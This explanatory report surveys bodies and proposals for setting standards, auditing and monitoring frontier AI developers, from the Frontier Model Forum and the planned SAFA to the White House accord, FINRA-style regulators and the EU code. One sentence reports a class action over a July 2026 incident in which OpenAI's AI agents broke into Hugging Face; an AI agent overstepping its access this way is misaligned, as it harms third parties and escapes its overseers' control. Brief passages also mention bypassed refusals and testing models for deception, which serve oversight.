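# Consortia for Monitoring, Auditing and Setting Standards for General-Purpose AI Developers

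## What these consortia do, and the bodies that exist

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks. Frontier developers are the few companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the most capable in existence. Each largely decides for itself which dangers to test for, who does the testing and how much of the results to publish. A consortium is a standing body through which several organisations set rules, test or share information. Since 2016, companies, researchers and governments have founded several consortia for AI, which publish guidance, run benchmarks or pass warnings between members. None yet audits a frontier developer against a standard that the developer must meet. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body that might come closer to doing this, tentatively named the Standards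 Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The frontier of AI keeps moving, so any body of this kind needs a rule for which developers are on it. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Our mission*, counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests for dangerous capabilities. A model released in December 2026 would therefore have to beat everything in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, but not newer models. The Forum, an industry body, chose this broad definition to include more companies than the one or two in the lead. Under this rule, a company can also lose its frontier status if other companies' models improve and its own do not.

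### One promise and three jobs

If a developer promises that "our model will not help make biological weapons", an outsider has almost no way to show that the promise is false. "Help" might mean repeating a fact from a textbook or explaining to a novice why a virus culture keeps dying, and the promise leaves open whether the company has tested for either.

Setting a standard means replacing the promise with a written requirement specific enough for an outsider to check. Its writers have to decide what counts as help, which version of the model to test, whether to switch off its trained refusals during the test, and what the company must do if the result is bad. The research group SecureBio has already built one possible test, the Virology Capabilities Test, with money from a fund that the Frontier Model Forum supports. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes it as 322 questions,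 with original micrographs and photographs, on practical troubleshooting in virus research. A standard could require every developer to run such a test before release, and to add specified protections if the model does as well as a trained virologist.

At present each company sets its own risk thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their published frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Only Meta's stated its thresholds as outcomes, though the reviewers thought Meta had set the trigger for protective measures too high. xAI gave numerical thresholds but did not explain which protections crossing them would trigger. Two companies could therefore make the same promise about biological weapons but be committed to quite different measures.

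An audit is a check by an outside party of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. For the biological promise, an auditor would want the raw test results as well as the published summary. The auditor would rerun part of the test, confirm that the model on sale is the one the company tested, and ask the staff who approved the release what they knew at the time. A company whose model scores very well can still fail the audit if it tested an earlier version or if a manager waived the protections that the score should have triggered. Companies do invite outside reviewers, but the Future of Life Institute judged in December 2025 that these reviews were "far from independent". The next edition of the institute's index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks, but that these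 sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

Monitoring covers the time between audits. Users find ways around a model's refusals, often soon after release, and the company itself changes the model, connects it to new tools or loosens a filter that annoyed paying customers. A promise that held during an audit can therefore fail a few months later, even if nobody lied. Whoever monitors the biological promise would collect reports of successful bypasses, notices of changes to the safeguards and accounts of serious attempts at misuse, and would need a way to call for a new audit when enough of these accumulate.

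One organisation need not set standards, audit and monitor. A consortium might write the standards and leave the audits to separate firms that it has accredited, which means it has formally approved them as competent and independent and can withdraw that approval. The three jobs still depend on one another. Auditors can only offer an opinion if they have no standard to apply. Their audits also need to be combined with monitoring, because an audit covers only a short period and the product changes throughout the year.

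The word "standard" also has a narrower use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) adopts a definition of an international standard as a document that is developed by consensus, approved by a recognised body, and reviewed every few years. Such documents encode practice that an industry has built up over decades. Frontier AI is too new to have that experience, and much of the interest in a consortium comes from the hope that a smaller group could write usable requirements sooner and revise them more often.

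### Who votes, and who can compel

Four kinds of body could do this work.

An industry consortium has only companies as members. They fund it and sit on its board, though they may invite outsiders to workshops. A multi-stakeholder body also gives seats and votes to other groups, such as researchers, civil society or governments. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a government agency. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A public agency is part of the state and gets its powers from the law.

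These labels don't separate who has a vote from who can force a company to do something. A body with a balanced board may have no power over anybody, and companies could sign a contract with penalties without giving anyone else a vote. The public route can also leave some of the rule-writing to companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that the companies hold much of the technical expertise and that lawmakers still lack evidence about which rules work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

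One weakness of public agencies is that their capacity rises and falls with politics. The American office that tests frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that the office had no permanent replacement.

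Competing developers want a common body mainly because a company that takes precautions alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If one developer spends six more weeks testing for biological misuse and makes its model refuse more borderline questions from biology students, it pays for the staff and computing, releases later, and loses some customers to a rival that did neither. Everyone, including the rival, benefits from the lower chance of a catastrophe. A rule that binds all developers removes most of the disadvantage. Google DeepMind and Anthropic made roughly this case in Europe in the late summer of 2026, when they argued that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could avoid a competitive "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

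The argument holds only among the companies that the rule covers, since a serious competitor outside the body gains from every week that members spend on tests. Companies also have less public-spirited reasons to join. Members can steer the rules toward what they already do, and they can point to a working private scheme when a legislature is considering a stricter one. These motives don't make the first reason false, but they do make the companies' enthusiasm weak evidence that a given body would restrain them.

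### Promises without a body behind them

AI companies made voluntary pledges before any body had a remit over frontier models. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the Biden White House eight voluntary commitments, and eight more companies signed up that September. The signatories promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, including biological risks, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, and to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. The White House named no auditor and attached no penalty, so each company judged for itself whether it had done enough red-teaming.

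Later pledges were more detailed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies that had published such protocols by March 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The Seoul commitments therefore produced documents that outsiders could read, which the 2023 commitments often had not, but the companies still wrote the protocols and judged their own compliance.

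AI developers still make pledges. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten principles for a "human-centred" approach to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, after which the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference charity, drafted the text. Unlike a pledge, a consortium has staff, a budget and further meetings after the signing, so it might at least notice when someone has not kept to the terms.

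*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), by Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, was an early academic proposal for that missing body. They thought that the people then testing models for dangerous abilities were too few and too similar, that effort was going to the wrong places, and that incentives discouraged evaluators from being candid. They proposed an international consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators that would coordinate testing and help manage the response to bad results. The plan was mainly about testing, and its next steps were consultation, further research, workshops and fundraising. Nobody has built the consortium in that form. Its central idea, putting developers and their evaluators in the same organisation, remains contentious because it would give evaluators access and a steady role but make them less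 independent of the companies.

### The bodies that exist

The oldest of the bodies is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Its members also include universities, media organisations and civil society groups, and people from outside industry sit on its board. It launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020 and published guidance in 2023 on the safe release of general-purpose models, with more demanding advice for more capable models and more open kinds of release. Developers can follow all, some or none of this guidance, since the Partnership does not audit its members and cannot penalise them. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its member companies. This is the judgement of one dissatisfied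 member, but it illustrates the risk that outsiders may have little influence in a body that makes no binding decisions, even when they have a seat.

The Frontier Model Forum is narrower and more closely tied to the developers of general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join such a forum. It is an industry consortium in the strict sense. American tax law classes it with business leagues, member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The founders' original statement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board. The Forum does not lobby.

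The Frontier Model Forum has six members. It announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining the four founders, and its *Membership* page lists all six companies as current members. At the end of 2025, its board had one person from each company. Its home page lists only the four founders.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, support third-party evaluations, and commit to helping fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Several of these conditions are close to requirements an auditor could use, but the Forum presents them as criteria for admission and describes no later inspection to check whether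 members still meet them.

The Forum mostly produces documents, some of which are useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eighteen short issue briefs and five longer technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects including biological and cyber risks, the security of AI agents and incident reporting. Five of the eighteen briefs have the word "preliminary" in their titles. The brief most relevant to the promise about biological weapons, from May 2025, covers biosafety thresholds. It reports an emerging consensus among companies on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. An earlier brief sorts the results of biological tests into those that companies can make public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. A standard-setter could build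 on both briefs, though neither is binding on the Forum's members.

The Forum also funds research and shares safety information among its members. Its members and several philanthropic donors supported the AI Safety Fund, a pool of about $12 million for outside research. The fund made twelve grants worth $4 million in its first round and eleven worth more than $5.2 million in its second, in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund's management after the institute that had run it began to wind down. *FMF Information Sharing* summarises an agreement the member firms signed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as new ways round their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is the closest any existing body comes to monitoring frontier developers. However, the companies report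 to one another, so the public learns little and nobody can tell what a member has left out.

The Frontier Model Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science, and to help information flow. They do not include auditing or punishment. The Forum has published a technical report on how third parties might assess developers, but it does not carry out such assessments itself and could not do so on its present budget. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025, enough for a small staff and a series of workshops. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that a body able to test the most powerful models would need "substantial" funding to attract technical talent and pay for large-scale computing.

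The US Commerce Department set up a consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2024 to support the new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, including frontier developers, universities, civil society groups and the Frontier Model Forum. Members work with government scientists on methods for testing models and managing their risks. The broad membership helps the consortium collect knowledge but makes it harder to reach decisions. NIST is a scientific body that writes voluntary guidance, and it has no power to fine a company or stop a release. The consortium's purposes also change with the administration. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement for members had dropped its references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had added reducing "ideological bias" as a priority.

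Companies and academic researchers formed MLCommons in 2020 to run common tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. It has since added AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on their answers to hazardous requests, including requests about weapons of mass destruction. Any standard for frontier models would need competitors to accept the same measurement, and MLCommons has experience in getting them to do so. Its grades cover only how a system responds to a set of prompts, not whether the developer guards its model weights or overrules its safety staff, and a developer with a poor grade can still sell the product.

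The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is the newest of these organisations and the only one devoted to auditing. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to make outside audits of frontier developers normal practice. AVERI is a non-profit with no member companies, so it is not a consortium, but a consortium that wanted audits would probably draw on its work. With researchers at other institutions, it has proposed a scale of assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports. It does research and argues for audits but is not an auditing firm, and it cannot force a company to give auditors access.

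In July 2026 technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported as an effort to promote safety and security. The case for another body is that no organisation can inspect a frontier developer, compare what it finds with a common standard, and impose consequences based on the result. The bodies listed above provide a good deal of guidance and some testing, and the members of one exchange warnings.

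### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The three largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then held private talks for some time. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks were under way before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that grew out of the Hassabis proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety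 Group Takes Shape* gave the body's name and most of the details. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

OpenAI's confirmation is on the record, but nearly everything else about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Other outlets have mostly repeated that account, so their reports should not count as independent confirmation.

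The companies had first wanted the government involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order for a body with federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li (2026), in a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. SAFA as reported is therefore a second choice, and it lacks the public agency oversight that FINRA has and that the developers had originally asked for.

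Li gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned functions. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for the organisations and individuals that audit developers. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which could mean taking a pledge from Seoul or from a company's own framework and specifying what a developer must do to keep it. These functions would involve SAFA in all three jobs: writing standards, preparing for audits by others, and at least the reporting side of monitoring. The standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026).

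Whether SAFA would test models itself was still under discussion. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for the testing that frontier models increasingly require. Some of them, Li reports, wanted to add tests to CAISI's, but the group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. A SAFA that only writes rules and approves auditors could be small, but one that tests models would need scarce specialists, a lot of computing power, and access to unreleased systems belonging to its members' competitors.

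Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would write the criteria for which models are advanced enough to need assessment, but the working group did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of openly downloadable models in the first round. They might come under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep newcomers out, and that developers of open models would have little part in writing rules that would later apply to them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

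The group was also discussing who would run it. Candidates for chief executive, chair and similar posts included Sriram Krishnan, who was an AI policy adviser in the Trump White House until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At least some of these people had not yet heard from the companies. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

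Stan found that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. A member that failed an audit, refused one or hid an incident might face expulsion, publicity, a contractual penalty or nothing. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the whole project and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. As of 5 December 2026, no launch had been reported.

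## Choosing between a voluntary and a regulatory body

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning, would have no government backing. Such backing matters mainly when a developer refuses to submit a model for testing or wants to release one that failed. Under some arrangements the other members can then only complain, while under others an official can keep the model off the market. The table lists five arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is rough because FINRA can put a broker out of business, whereas companies are free not to sign the European code.

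| Arrangement | Who can compel a company | What happens if it refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Nobody | Criticism | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Private body under an agency | The private body, with an agency reviewing its decisions | A fine, or expulsion from the trade | FINRA, for US brokers |
| Licensed private verifiers | The state, by requiring or rewarding a verifier's certificate | The company loses a legal defence, or the right to operate | SB 813, a California bill of 2025 |
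| Code with legal weight | The European Commission | The company must show by other means that it obeys the law | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Public agency | The agency | The company breaks the law if it releases the model | The Federal Aviation Administration, for aircraft |

### Pledges to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Later White House statements list xAI as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories accepted. A company should monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, with attention to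 cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should hear from all of them and make sure the problems they find get fixed.

Listed companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. But the outside firm follows published accounting and auditing standards. The accord has no equivalent for AI, although its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

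It also had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each must also announce a process for putting the controls in place by then. The companies promised "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. An auditor who starts in December may therefore begin before the client has decided what its controls must achieve, and the client will write those standards itself. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and *Trump's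 AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to cover.

A company that misses these dates only breaks a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, asked who audits the auditors.

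Companies could also stay out of the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which the others agreed to it, but that neither company signed. Faisal adds that the task force will now communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum. Yet two of the signatories, Nvidia and xAI, do not belong to the Forum, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon.

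The accord is still more useful than the 2023 pledges in one respect, because from January a journalist can ask Meta to name its auditor, which is much easier to check than whether Meta has done enough red-teaming. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as a completed achievement.

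The United States has a separate voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. It rests on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", an executive order on models with advanced cyber abilities that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*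 stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permits.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) nevertheless advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finished the detailed framework in early August. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that much of it remained confidential. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the tests are demanding or whether a developer has declined to take part.

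In June the government went beyond voluntary cooperation and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. That summer OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that both companies considered the government's actions excessive given the safety problems officials had found. Without a formal regulator, the companies thus still faced officials who could use other laws against them and had no settled rules for when to do so. This helps explain why several chief executives asked for a regulator within a few weeks of one another.

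### FINRA, and the plan to copy it

FINRA has power over brokers because federal law bars most firms that trade securities for the public from doing business unless they belong to a registered association, a type of body Congress created in 1938. For nearly all of these firms, that association is FINRA, so a broker who dislikes a FINRA rule cannot resign and keep trading. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and brings disciplinary cases, and the SEC oversees all three activities. The SEC must approve most new rules before they take effect, and it can add to or delete existing ones. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

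Compulsory membership, government approval of rules and a right of appeal depend on one another. A strict association would lose its members if they were free to leave. But if membership were compulsory without government approval of rules and a right of appeal, nobody in government could stop established firms from using the association against smaller rivals.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI on this pattern, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier. It would then work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the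 companies when developing tests, but later it would write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the situation were serious enough, it might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis wrote, the government could require frontier models to pass it before anyone deployed them in the United States. The requirement could cover foreign and openly downloadable models, but not models below the frontier. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

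Musk, Nadella and Sam Altman of OpenAI all praised the plan, as did Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) called it politically astute because it would start as voluntary and the companies would pay for it. The plan's least developed part is the transition from voluntary to compulsory. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough, and a developer that expected to fail would have good reason to argue that they needed more work. Kahn quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now heads the safety non-profit LawZero, as saying that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

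The Trump administration was working on something similar at the same time. According to the Bloomberg story, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run and what part the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, were privately held. Other agencies could also supervise such a regulator. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with express authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures firms and the Federal Trade Commission oversees one for horse racing. None of the three agencies knows much about AI.

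By August officials were circulating a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to two people who had seen it (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Progress had stopped by the end of the month, as *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also noted. Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang had both opposed the proposed regulator in public, and Zuckerberg reportedly also telephoned Trump about it. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) observed that both models then under consideration would have left industry in charge, so the objection was not to a new government agency.

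A few weeks later, Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, and their conversation led to the idea for the accord. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Stan's account relies on unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor and Politico, but the two outlets did their own reporting. If the account is right, two leading opponents of the supervised body shaped the pledge that the administration adopted instead, which has no supervisor or penalty.

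Even if signed, the order would have given the new organisation much less power than FINRA has. A president can direct federal agencies to work with a private body, but only Congress can make membership a condition of doing business, as it did for brokers. The June order disclaims licensing powers in any case. A body founded by executive order could have tested willing companies' models under an official's supervision, which is roughly the first stage of the Hassabis plan without the second.

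### Private verifiers with a public licence

FINRA has no competitor, but in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a system in which several private regulators compete for customers. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. To operate lawfully, each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but it may choose which and may later switch. The government inspects the regulators rather than the companies, and it withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fail to achieve the outcome.

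Competition gives the private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking a model, which a monopoly or a government department might never look for. It also gives them a reason to be lenient, because a strict regulator may lose its clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving wrong medical advice, where a few months of data would distinguish a good regulator from a bad one. But attacks using biological weapons that a model helped make are so rare that every regulator's clients would probably have the same record of zero until the first attack. The government would so have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require the expertise it hoped to get from them.

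California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was a milder version. As first written, it would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could still have sold uncertified models, but certification would have given them a defence in court if a model injured someone or damaged property. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025, though it did pass SB 53, a disclosure law, that year.

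The pressure such a bill would put on developers depends on how much they fear being sued, and they have more reason to fear it now than in 2025. OpenAI faces a class action over a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Duball reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A legal defence would therefore be valuable to both companies, but it would leave people harmed by a model to bear the loss when a verifier makes a mistake. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, argues that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the dangers. On that view, a certificate that reduces liability would weaken one of the few pressures developers already face.

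### The European code

The European Union wrote its legal duties first and left the details for a code of practice. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. These duties are so broad that they raise the same difficulty as a company's promise about biological weapons, since "evaluate" could mean an afternoon of testing or three months of it.

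The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and civil society. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

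Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to evaluate its models and report serious incidents in Europe because the law requires it. Microsoft and Amazon took on no duties when they declined to sign the White House accord. Both texts are formally voluntary, but the European arrangement is stronger because companies that don't sign still have legal duties.

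The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to know how it will treat a large American company that argues with it.

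The code is meant to serve until Europe's standards organisations write harmonised standards. If a company follows one of these, officials must presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Europe uses such standards for products from toys to lifts. They give companies more certainty than the code does, but they need broad agreement and usually take years to write, while tests for frontier models can go out of date in months.

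An industry consortium could have considerable influence under these rules without any powers of its own. If its members agreed on a good way to test whether a model helps users culture viruses, the code's drafters or a standards committee could adopt it, and the Commission would enforce it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic sought roughly this role in the summer of 2026, when they pressed Europe to rely more on industry practice. If they succeeded, the companies would also influence what the law requires in practice, including what it requires of a non-member like Meta that had no part in the discussion.

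### An agency that can stop a release

Amodei asked for the most direct form of control, proposing in an essay about a month before the Hassabis plan that the United States regulate AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for passenger service until the FAA has certified its design, and the agency can later ground the whole fleet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the proposals and finds that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all support outside testing before release, a focus on the few models that could cause a catastrophe, and American leadership. They differ on the government's role. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary participation. Altman prefers an international forum under American leadership, similar to the International Atomic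 Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

The disagreement between Amodei and Hassabis is partly about how good the tests are now. The FAA can refuse a certificate with some confidence because engineers have spent a century learning how wings and engines fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much danger a given score on a virology test indicates. An agency that blocks releases using poor tests will stop some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and the approval may reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. That is the best argument for beginning with a voluntary stage. But developers release new models every few months and are not waiting for the science of testing to mature. An agency with blocking power could also start by using it only in the clearest cases, such as when a developer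 refuses to be tested.

Aviation also shows how a public agency can come to depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to the manufacturers' own employees because it lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to do it all. It did so with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for supervising too loosely. Even so, the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States, and did so for 20 months, while nobody has comparable power over the signatories of the White House accord.

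Congress would have to create such an agency, and no bill for one is close to passing. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. Speaker Johnson said in September that the recommendations in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

### What Congress may delegate

Copying FINRA raises a constitutional problem that a public agency would avoid. American courts are wary of laws that give private parties government power over others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because the producers' boards only proposed prices, which a public commission approved or changed. The usual reading is that a private body may help an agency but must remain under its authority.

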